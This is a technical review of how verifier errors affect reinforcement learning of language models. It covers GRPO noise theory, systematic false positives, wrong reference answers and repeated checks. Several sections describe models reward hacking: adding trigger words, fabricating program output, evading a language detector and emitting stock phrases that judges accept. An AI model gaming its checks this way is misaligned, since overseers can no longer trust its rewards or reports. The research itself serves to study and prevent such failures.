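accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565F + 0.577M − 0.936F² − 1.052M² − 1.978FM + 0.0344 log₂ n

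Each doubling of the group size adds 3.4 percentage points, or 6.2 for the smaller model. But the equation has no term that combines group size with the error rates, so the gap between a good and a bad verifier has the same value in it at every group size. The equation therefore can't show that the gap persists as the group size grows.

An additional experiment, with equal rates of both errors and groups of 4 to 64 responses, had more mixed results. The larger model did better with 64 responses and 30% errors of each kind than with 4 responses and no errors. The same was true of the smaller model even with 40% errors of each kind. In these cases, generating 16 times as many responses made up for the errors. At p = 0.5, error rates of 30% give φ = 0.4, so an update needs about six times as many responses to be as reliable as one without errors.

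The experiment also varied group size, whereas the theory is about the number of training steps. A larger group makes each update more reliable but doesn't make it much larger on average, so if errors slow learning, the remedy is more steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off well before then at all noise levels. They also note that models took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy when errors were frequent, and that they did not explore this trade-off.

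### Why false positives may cost more at the same J

In the two code-generation settings with J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives, a difference of about eight of the 594 validation problems. Based on this difference, Rad and colleagues warn developers that false positives are especially dangerous.

The base rate may explain this, because about seven in eight responses were wrong at the start of training. According to the equation of motion, initial learning is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives if groups are very large, but 1.25 times as fast in groups of eight. The measured ratio of gains is about 1.8, which is larger than the ratio predicted for groups of eight.

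Problems that the model never solves may account for some of the rest. With F = 0.7, 94% of groups on such a problem produce an update that is pure noise, compared with none if the verifier makes only false negatives. The average speed doesn't capture this extra noise.

If the base rate explains why false positives do more harm, false negatives should do more harm on easy problems, because replacing p with 1 − p in the equation swaps the two settings. A model that starts out solving 87% of its problems should therefore learn 1.25 times as fast with only false positives as with only false negatives. Another test would be to repeat the existing experiment and record each training problem's true base rate. The run with only false positives should then learn more slowly than the other run on problems with p below 0.5 and faster on problems with p above 0.5. If false positives did more harm at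 every base rate, something else would have to explain the difference, such as the reinforcement of particular mistakes.

The experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues is weak evidence for the base-rate explanation. They report that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. The table shows how much each kind of error changes final accuracy in their fitted equations.

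| Model | Accuracy without errors, groups of 8 | 50% false positives only | 50% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 40% | −14 points | −10 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | +5 points | +3 points |

False negatives are slightly worse than false positives for the larger model, which solves most problems. False positives are worse for the smaller model, which solves fewer than half. This matches the base-rate argument's prediction, but the differences are small and each setting was run only once.

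The positive numbers for the larger model are weak evidence that errors help training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues place the best result at a false positive rate of about 30% and suggest that some false positives are beneficial, though they advise caution. In the same equation, a false negative rate of 27% is almost as beneficial. The squared terms are close to −(F + M)², and F + M is 1 − J, so the fitted accuracy depends almost entirely on J and peaks near J = 0.7. A parabola fitted to results that stay level at first and then drop steeply can have such a peak even if errors never help. The equation for the smaller model also fails at high error rates, giving an accuracy of −7% for groups of eight when both error rates are 50%.

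Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but they explain that their design can't separate the effects of the two rates. For each group of responses, one random draw determined whether all passes became failures, and another determined whether all failures became passes. If only one of these changes happens, every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the advantages change sign. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome.

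### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, who proposed the correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured much larger losses than the other groups. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in these experiments, depending heavily on the model. The training ran for a fixed number of passes, with a KL penalty but without the clipping that GRPO uses to limit the size of an update.

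Each of these choices can turn a slowdown into a lower score:

- **The number of steps.** A slower run scores lower at any point before it levels off. This affects every experiment here, including those without a KL penalty.
- **The KL penalty.** With a penalty, the theory itself predicts that errors lower the end point. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also used one, so their persistent gap doesn't contradict the theory.
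- **Clipping.** The equation of motion assumes steps so small that clipping hardly matters. In a short comparison, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about six points, which suggests that the steps in the unclipped runs were not small.

A direct test would compare noisy runs with and without a KL penalty, keep clipping in both, and continue well past the point where the clean run levels off. None of these experiments met all these conditions, so the predicted end point remains untested. The runs by Plesner and colleagues come closest at low noise, where learning slowed only modestly and the noisy runs had enough time to catch up with the clean one.

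The model family matters in ways that the theory doesn't explain. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. Under GRPO, the base rate p couldn't explain this, because reversing the rewards for a whole group multiplies its average advantages by J whatever p is, and it is not obvious why PPO should differ. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on MBPP, its best reward was 0.658 without errors and between 0.643 and 0.678 at the noise levels they tested. But even without errors, its reward later fell to 0.505. Errors may therefore hasten an instability that Llama already has in this kind of training. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, random errors usually only delayed learning, but a false negative rate of 50% lowered an OLMo model's final performance.

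Verifier errors can also cause harm that doesn't show up in the score on the trained task. Gupta and Joshi note that uncorrected errors in Cai and colleagues' experiments lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9. The equation of motion treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't describe such side effects.

### When random rewards improve a model

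A reward that is independent of correctness has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), however, Shao, Li and colleagues found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, as Gupta and Joshi report. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

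Other experiments with uninformative rewards didn't produce such gains, even with Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B improved by only 0.6 points in the code-generation runs at J = 0, and Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn when Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping. GRPO typically stops rewarding changes that take a token's probability outside a range of 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. Plesner and colleagues derive that, when positive and negative advantages are equally likely, their updates cancel if the probability is inside this range and move it back toward the range on balance if it is outside.

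This push varies by token. If a token has a probability of 0.9, that probability can rise to at most 1.11 times its old value, so it can leave the clipping range only by falling, and the net push can then only raise it again. A rare token's probability can leave the range in either direction. Clipping could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and according to this explanation, strengthening that habit helps it solve problems. Models without a similarly useful habit would gain nothing.

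A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark's problems before this training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Contamination explains why the improvement depended on the model and the test set. It doesn't explain why a reward with no information makes a model recall more answers, so clipping or some other mechanism is probably also needed.

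The third explanation is that a strong model can improve under almost any reward. Its proponents calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful signal, and they found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. Those gains conflict with the claim that only Qwen benefits, but the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Training with random rewards on problems published after the model's release, once with clipping and once without, would help distinguish the first two explanations.

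The dispute affects how to interpret experiments with partly random rewards. If a model improves at J = 0.2, some of the gain may not come from the verifier, and measuring that part requires a run at J = 0 with the same model and data. Lv and colleagues included such a run and saw no learning, so their result at 40% probably depends on the remaining signal. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

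## Errors that depend on the response

When a verifier's errors are systematic, its T and F depend on the responses the model currently writes. Training changes those responses, so error rates measured before training can become badly wrong even though the verifier has not changed.

### How F can rise while the verifier stays the same

Suppose 20% of the responses to a prompt are correct, and the verifier accepts a random 90% of the correct ones. It always accepts one rare kind of wrong response, which makes up 1% of the wrong ones, and always rejects the common kind, which makes up the other 99%. F is therefore 0.01 and J is 0.89, better than for the lenient verifier in earlier sections.

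Training changes this mixture roughly according to the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s × average reward), where s = 1/β increases as the penalty weakens. Relative to the common wrong kind, correct responses become more likely by a factor of exp(0.9s) and the rare wrong kind by a factor of exp(s).

| Reward strength s | Accuracy | Responses accepted | F | J |
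|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 59% | 56% | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 90% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 92% | 90% | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 77% | 92% | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 14% | 99% | 1.00 | −0.10 |

At first, almost all of the model's gains are real. But as the common mistakes disappear, most of the wrong responses that remain are ones the verifier accepts, which raises F. Accuracy peaks when F reaches T, where J is zero, and then falls. The acceptance rate keeps rising, as it did in repeated fine-tuning with mixed errors.

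If the verifier accepted every correct response, the correct responses and the rare wrong ones would grow at the same rate. J would approach zero without turning negative, and accuracy would level off at 96%. The share of wrong responses among the accepted ones would stay at 3.8% throughout, even as F rose from 0.01 to almost 1.

Few studies have measured such changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the model's own most common answer served as the reference. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge graded medical answers against lists of criteria. Among newly credited criteria, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. Gupta and Joshi still call the change in error rates a hypothesis for verifiers with a trusted reference answer.

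### Controlled errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to a perfect verifier to see how each kind affects training. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses per problem. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the trained models solved on the first attempt.

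| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, F = 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, T = 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain word related to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

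Systematic false positives did far more damage than random ones, and the damage depended on what triggered them. With the numerical tolerance, F rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more from the groups. With the polite word, the model mostly added it to otherwise sound calculations. With the programming word, the model wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output.

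A model whose accuracy stalls at 64% to 69% may have learned little more than to be consistent. The untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of problems at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes its output less random. Given 16 attempts, the model trained with the polite word still solved 90.0% of problems, close to the 91.0% solved by the model trained without errors.

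The collapse is harder to reconcile with the theory of random errors. These verifiers accepted every correct response, so T was 1 and J could not be negative. According to the equation of motion, accuracy should have risen or stalled, but it fell to almost zero.

The equation fails here because it assumes that training can change only correctness. Training can also change a habit, such as writing programs, that affects many responses together. Suppose 10% of responses show the habit and only 2% of those are correct, while 22% of the others are correct. Overall accuracy is 20%. If the verifier accepts every response with the habit and makes no other errors, F is 0.12 and J is 0.88. But a response with the habit always gets a reward of 1, and one without it gets 0.22 on average. If training spreads the habit to every response and changes nothing else, accuracy falls to 2%.

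In a model with one parameter for the habit, the expected update is

q(1 − q) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it)

where q is the habit's frequency. A perfect verifier would give 0.02 − 0.22 = −0.20 in the last factor, and this verifier gives 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. Random errors would only have multiplied the −0.20 by J. Systematic errors can reverse the direction for one habit while J, averaged over all responses, stays high.

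### Frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues describe a trigger by how often it appears before training and by its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. The conditional advantage is positive if those responses are correct more often than other responses to the same problem.

They measured both for three-word phrases in 10,240 responses from the untrained model. They then trained one model for each of about 60 phrases, using a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern they found.

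| Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied good work spread and left accuracy at a middling level, whether or not they were common at first. Phrases that accompanied bad work were disastrous if they were common at first, but harmless if they were rare. The formula for the habit suggests that this is because a rare habit has a small q and so spreads slowly, which gives the model time to get better at the task. As the other responses become correct, they earn almost as much reward as those with the habit, so the habit has little advantage left to make it spread.

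Egashira and colleagues used only phrases with a frequency between 5% and 15%, so "rare" and "common" have a narrow meaning in this experiment. They did only one run per phrase, and 18 runs hit a time limit before the planned 300 steps.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues do not state this rule, and the four runs don't fit it. The products for the two harmful-looking phrases differ only by a factor of two, but one model ended at 89% and the other at 2%. The models for the two phrases with positive products ended between those figures.

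How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the programming word caused a false acceptance only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and the Qwen model got worse at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. This fits the formula if responses with the habit are almost never correct. Their average reward is then 0.5 or 0.8, and the habit stops being an advantage once the other responses are correct more often than that.

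### A smaller error region that did more harm

One comparison is direct evidence against judging a verifier by its initial F. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts answers close to the correct one and halved the region of wrong answers it accepts, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, so F was lower at the start. But both models ended up less accurate than with the full region, and the difference was larger for OLMo.

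Egashira and colleagues suggest that a model learns to overestimate or underestimate when the verifier accepts wrong answers on only one side of the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the accepted answers are evenly spread. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the accepted answers average 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, they average 105, and the model learns to overestimate. With repeated filtering, the regression model of Yi and colleagues similarly drifted toward the centre of the accepted interval.

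Some systematic errors were hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response in a certain length range, F mostly stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The model did worse when the range was wide or lay near 300, about the average length that responses reach in ordinary training.

The same error can also affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the programming word, so that error had no effect on it. The numerical tolerance had only stalled the two base models, but it made this model's accuracy collapse at every setting except 0.01%.

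Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and the broad pattern held. These results all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed, usually so that a response with one simple property earned a reward on every problem.

### Test suites with natural gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the false positives of real test suites in a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps with GRPO. In five runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per problem. In five others, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per problem. Zhang then used the extra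 tests to grade both sets of models on 292 new problems.

The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new problems they did only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. This was within the limit Zhang had set in advance, a loss below 1.5 points.

But neither set of models learned much. They improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about two points on average. The loss Zhang had agreed to tolerate was equal to most of that gain, and even the upper end of the interval, 0.74 points, is more than a third of it. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss in points, but not a sizeable slowdown in learning.

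The extra tests are an imperfect verifier too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that only 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The stricter verifier's false negatives may therefore have held back the models trained with it.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. On most of the problems where false positives persisted, the untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong output. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

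Zhang compares this with the theory of random errors, which predicts that wrong responses disappear when J is positive. Zhang does not settle why their share stayed flat in two of three model families. The calculation with two kinds of wrong response may explain this. A wrong program that always passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so training does not remove it, and its share among accepted programs stays constant. F can still rise meanwhile, because wrong programs that fail the tests become rarer.

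The results probably differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because of what the model can carry over from one problem to the next. A habit such as writing a certain word earned a reward on every arithmetic problem. A gap in one problem's tests lets a program that mishandles, say, an empty list earn a reward, but that program is useless on other problems. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang verified were different, so the model had not converged on a single wrong program even there.

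In a further experiment, Zhang trained two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps, and they also showed no growth in false positives. The result is less certain for Llama than for DeepSeek-Coder, because the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points in Llama. A larger model, or one trained for longer, could still find an exploit that works on many problems, such as a way to interfere with the tests.

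### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, even a flawless answer checker rejects every correct response, so T is 0, and accepts every response that makes the same mistake as the reference. If a fraction f of the model's wrong responses make that mistake, J is −f.

The source of the wrong answer therefore matters. An arbitrary number will rarely match anything the model writes, so f is near zero and the problem gives almost no signal. If the reference is a mistake the model often makes, f may be 0.4, and training reinforces the mistake. Two studies used references of this kind and came to different conclusions.

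*Spurious Rewards* claimed that training on entirely wrong answers works nearly as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the dataset behind this claim, in which the wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a language model judge and manual inspection, they found that 16.4% of the data was not reliably wrong, because the original reference had missed a valid answer or the checker had failed to recognise one. They removed these cases and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems.

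When trained with only wrong references, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for presenting an answer in the requested format. It beat the untrained model on the first attempt, but scored up to 6.1 points lower than that model when both had several attempts. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

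The correct answers hidden in the old dataset may explain only part of the earlier, more favorable result. By linear interpolation between those two losses, 16% fewer wrong references would reduce the loss by about 1.5 points. The earlier study reported a loss of less than 5 points on MATH-500, compared with 9 here, a difference of more than 4 points.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the reference answers to some problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Most models performed about as well as with clean data when up to 30% of the references were replaced. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, did worse once half of the references were wrong.

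The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Zhu and Kang ask how far a model falls short of one trained on clean data, while Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether it still improves. A model can score several points below one trained on clean data and still achieve most of the same gain.

The choice of problems probably matters too. Zhu and Kang used problems that the model had answered wrongly, so many of them were hard for it. During training, the model earned 149% more reward from wrong references than from correct ones, because it already tended to write the wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, with equal numbers at each difficulty level. On the easier problems, the model seldom writes the answer that a wrong reference gives, so often no response in the group earns a reward and the group produces no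 update.

Correct references can also outweigh a larger number of wrong ones. If a fraction g of references is wrong, the average J over all problems is

(1 − g) − g × f = 1 − g(1 + f)

With f = 0.4, this reaches zero when 71% of references are wrong. With reversed verdicts, as in the experiments by Lv and colleagues, it reaches zero at 50%. The average is a rough guide, because some problems affect the model more strongly than others. It also doesn't account for the way sound reasoning helps on other problems, which a particular wrong answer usually doesn't do.

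Both studies got their results in mathematics with Qwen models, so model family can't explain the difference between them. It does seem to explain differences within the second study. Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's weakness to its pretraining. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong references, and its written reasoning often didn't support its final answer, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

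They tested this by changing the model before reinforcement learning. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning then improved this model even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong, but it did not improve the standard instruction-tuned version under the same conditions. Training the base model on the reasoning examples alone was not enough.

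When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random, wrong whole numbers as reference answers, it scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training, even though almost no response should have earned a reward. Accidental matches may be responsible, because a response that is the only one accepted in its group gets the largest possible advantage, even if it passed by accident.

### Where noise corrections failed

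Zhu and Kang also tested whether better algorithms could make up for wrong references. With half of the references wrong, they tried five alternatives to GRPO, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction using the true noise rates. None improved on plain GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

The forward correction could hardly have worked in this setting because it uses one T for all problems, while T was 1 on half of them and 0 on the other half. With an average T of 0.5, an accepted response has a weight of 0.5 and a rejected one a weight of −0.5. A correct response to a problem with a wrong reference is still rejected, so it gets the negative weight. Fixing this would require information about which references are wrong, which an average noise rate doesn't provide.

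Errors made by human annotators led to the same result. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one. With the forward correction, models trained on the original sample still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower, and one did much worse than it had without the forward correction.

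### Correct answers in the wrong language or format

False negatives can also be concentrated in one kind of response, but training then favors other kinds. In the arithmetic experiments, a verifier that rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format lowered Qwen's and OLMo's scores by less than a point. T rose as the models stopped using the format. But when the verifier instead rejected answers without that format, OLMo finished nine points below clean training.

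Egashira and colleagues tried an extreme version in which the verifier rejected every answer in English. T and J were both close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that misled the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. A model can learn to get around the verifier in this way only if it sometimes writes a response that passes. If the verifier rejects everything in one subject, the model learns nothing about that subject.

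Such errors also arise unintentionally. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, used an exact-match verifier to check answers to 80 school-level word problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Each model wrote eight responses to each problem in each language. The verifier accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected the following shares of the correct ones.

| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
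|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The cause was formatting. Of the 308 correct Japanese answers by Qwen3-8B that the verifier rejected, 307 had angle brackets around the number. The other two models formatted their English answers in similar ways. When the verifier had been tested on a fixed list of rewritten answers, its error rate was almost the same in all three languages, about 71%. That test could not detect the problem because the difference came from how each model writes in each language.

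If the rejections were random, they would slow learning much more in Japanese than in Chinese. At Qwen3-8B's average accuracy, φ would be 0.35 for Japanese and 0.84 for Chinese, so a reliable update would take about eight times as many responses in Japanese, and 1.4 times as many in Chinese, as it would with a perfect verifier. But the rejections depend on a visible habit, writing the brackets. Zhou and colleagues warn that training would suppress correct Japanese reasoning. The arithmetic experiments suggest that the model would more likely stop writing the brackets, provided it sometimes leaves them out.

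Their own training test is too small to decide this. After GRPO with a rule-based verifier, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, while the gap in verifier error between the best and worst language grew from 0.417 to 0.500. These figures come from 17 prompts with four responses each, so the rise in accuracy is only six more correct responses out of 68, and a single response changes one language's error rate by several points.

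### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi argue from their 58 studies that the structure of an error generally determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that its rate determines only how much is lost within each of these outcomes. In their view, the most important property of an error is whether the model can find and reproduce it.

The clearest support comes from the one-sided error region, where a verifier with a lower F did more harm. Cases with real verifiers also support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained against a language model judge ended up writing a stock opening phrase instead of an answer in 94% of its responses. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

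However, rates can also decide the outcome. The programming word led to collapse when it always worked, to a long delay when it worked 80% of the time, and to almost normal learning at 50%, although the structure of the error was the same in all three cases. Gupta and Joshi themselves report a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. A safer claim is that the rate at which the verifier accepts a particular kind of wrong response, compared with the reward for the alternatives, predicts much more than the average error rate does.

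The survey's categories are also hard to apply in advance. It calls a false positive exploitable if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, which may become clear only after training. It lists Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers among the errors that a model cannot exploit, but Zhu and Kang report that the model exploited them easily and collected more reward than on clean data. A model can evidently reproduce an error on one problem without being able to use it on others, and a division into exploitable and harmless errors omits this case.

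Gupta and Joshi use their distinction to reconcile studies that call an imperfect verifier good enough with one that calls noisy data destructive. They point out that the first group reversed rewards at random, while the other study used the model's own mistakes. That difference is real, but the measured losses are closer than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when they reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3 points with half of the references wrong. The models and algorithms differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but some of the apparent conflict is over whether a loss of three or four points is small.

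## More samples, more checks or a better verifier

A developer who wants better results from an imperfect verifier can draw more samples, check each sample more than once or improve the verifier itself. Drawing more samples makes it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but it can't raise accuracy above the verifier's precision. Additional checks can if they don't just repeat the earlier verdicts, because they change T and F, the rates at which correct and incorrect samples are accepted.

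### Checking the same response again

Suppose each check has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, and errors are independent. If two checks must both accept a response, a correct one passes with probability T² and an incorrect one with probability F². If one acceptance is enough, a response fails only when both checks reject it. The table also includes a majority vote of three. Precision is for p = 0.2, and the last column assumes checking stops once the outcome is settled.

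| Rule | T | F | J | T/F | Precision | Checks per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 9 | 69% | 1 |
| Both of two accept | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 81 | 95% | 1.26 |
| Either of two accepts | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 5.2 | 57% | 1.74 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.94 | 35 | 90% | 2.18 |

Requiring both checks to accept a sample gives the same Youden's index as a single check, and so does accepting it when either check does, but the two rules suit different uses. Requiring both is better for building a clean dataset. For best-of-n with three samples or fewer, accepting on either is slightly better, because so few samples leave little room to reject correct ones. With four or more, requiring both is better.

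In GRPO, whether it is better to require both checks to accept or to let either one suffice depends on the base rate p. At p = 0.2, the verdict correlation φ is 0.85 if both must accept and 0.67 if either is enough, so the either-check rule needs 1.6 times as many responses for an equally reliable update. At p = 0.8, the two φ values swap.

A second check can be wasted if the two verdicts are combined poorly. At p = 0.2, one verdict provides 0.358 bits of information, and the lenient rule's combined verdict provides 0.357. The two verdicts kept separate provide 0.526 bits, but the lenient rule treats "both accept" and "one accepts" the same, although the first is strong evidence and the second is none. A developer can keep that information by ranking responses by their number of acceptances.

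### When checks share their errors

Real checks tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on incorrect responses, both accept an incorrect response with probability

F² + ρF(1 − F)

The same formula applies to correct responses, with T in place of F. If the two checks are uncorrelated, requiring both to accept gives a likelihood ratio of 81. A correlation of 0.1 in both groups lowers it to 43, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 16. A deterministic verifier has a correlation of 1, which leaves the ratio at 9. J is 0.8 in every case, so it can't be used to detect when the second check has stopped helping.

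Iyengar models this by giving each response its own probability q of passing a check. Repeated checks are independent once q is fixed, but a wrong answer with a high q keeps passing. As the number of checks grows, a majority vote accepts every response with q above one half. F therefore approaches the share of wrong answers with q above one half, which may be higher than the F of a single check.

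Taking the majority of k checks lowers precision exactly when it raises the false positive rate F by a larger factor than it raises the true positive rate T. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers pass each check with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.05, so F is 0.47 for one check and approaches 0.6 for a majority of many checks. If the verifier always accepts 90% of correct answers and never accepts the rest, T stays at 0.9, and precision at p = 0.4 falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead passes each check with probability 0.6, T rises from 0.6 to nearly 1, and precision improves from 46% to 53% even though F rises.

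Both outcomes occur in practice. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and assigned each check to a randomly chosen judge.

| Effect of nine checks instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| F multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| T multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling per question | 0.717 to 0.718 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
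| Change in success with 64 samples | about zero | +4.8 points |

A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. F was 0.507 for a single check, and a majority vote can't reduce an error rate that is above one half, even when the judges are independent. A majority vote of independent judges would have raised T to almost 1, but the real judges raised it only from 0.931 to 0.955.

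The judges' error rates also varied with question difficulty. Using error rates averaged over all questions, Iyengar predicted an improvement of 10 points on GPQA with 64 samples, twice the real figure. Keeping each question's candidates and verdicts together gave a prediction of 4.6 points.

Using different models as judges does not guarantee independence either. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. If all pairs of judges were equally correlated, the correlation between any two would be about 0.44. They also report conflicting results for voting methods that allow for shared errors. One such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study aggregation recovered at most 11% of the loss caused by the judges' correlation. No one had tested either approach inside reinforcement learning.

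### Dividing a fixed budget

Checks and samples share the same compute budget. Suppose each sample and each check uses one unit of compute, and a developer runs k checks on every sample. A budget of B units then allows B/(k + 1) samples, rounded down. The table shows the probability of returning a correct answer at p = 0.2, using the verifier from the first table and a majority vote, and assuming independent errors.

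| Checks per sample | Budget 8 | Budget 32 | Budget 128 | Budget 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **48%** | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 35% | **77%** | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 66% | **96%** | 97% |
| 9 | 0% | 49% | 93% | **99.6%** |

When the budget is small, the main risk is that no sample is correct, so the developer should use it to draw more samples. Once the budget is large enough that a correct sample almost certainly exists, the main risk is choosing a wrong one, which repeated checks can reduce. If the verifier always repeats its first verdict, extra checks add no information, so one check per sample is best at every budget.

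Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes this choice using a pilot set of tasks, for which the developer has several samples, the verdicts on them and the right answers. It estimates how difficulty and error rates vary between tasks, and how strongly repeated checks agree. It then calculates the expected success of every option the budget allows, including different models and acceptance thresholds, and picks the option with the highest expected success.

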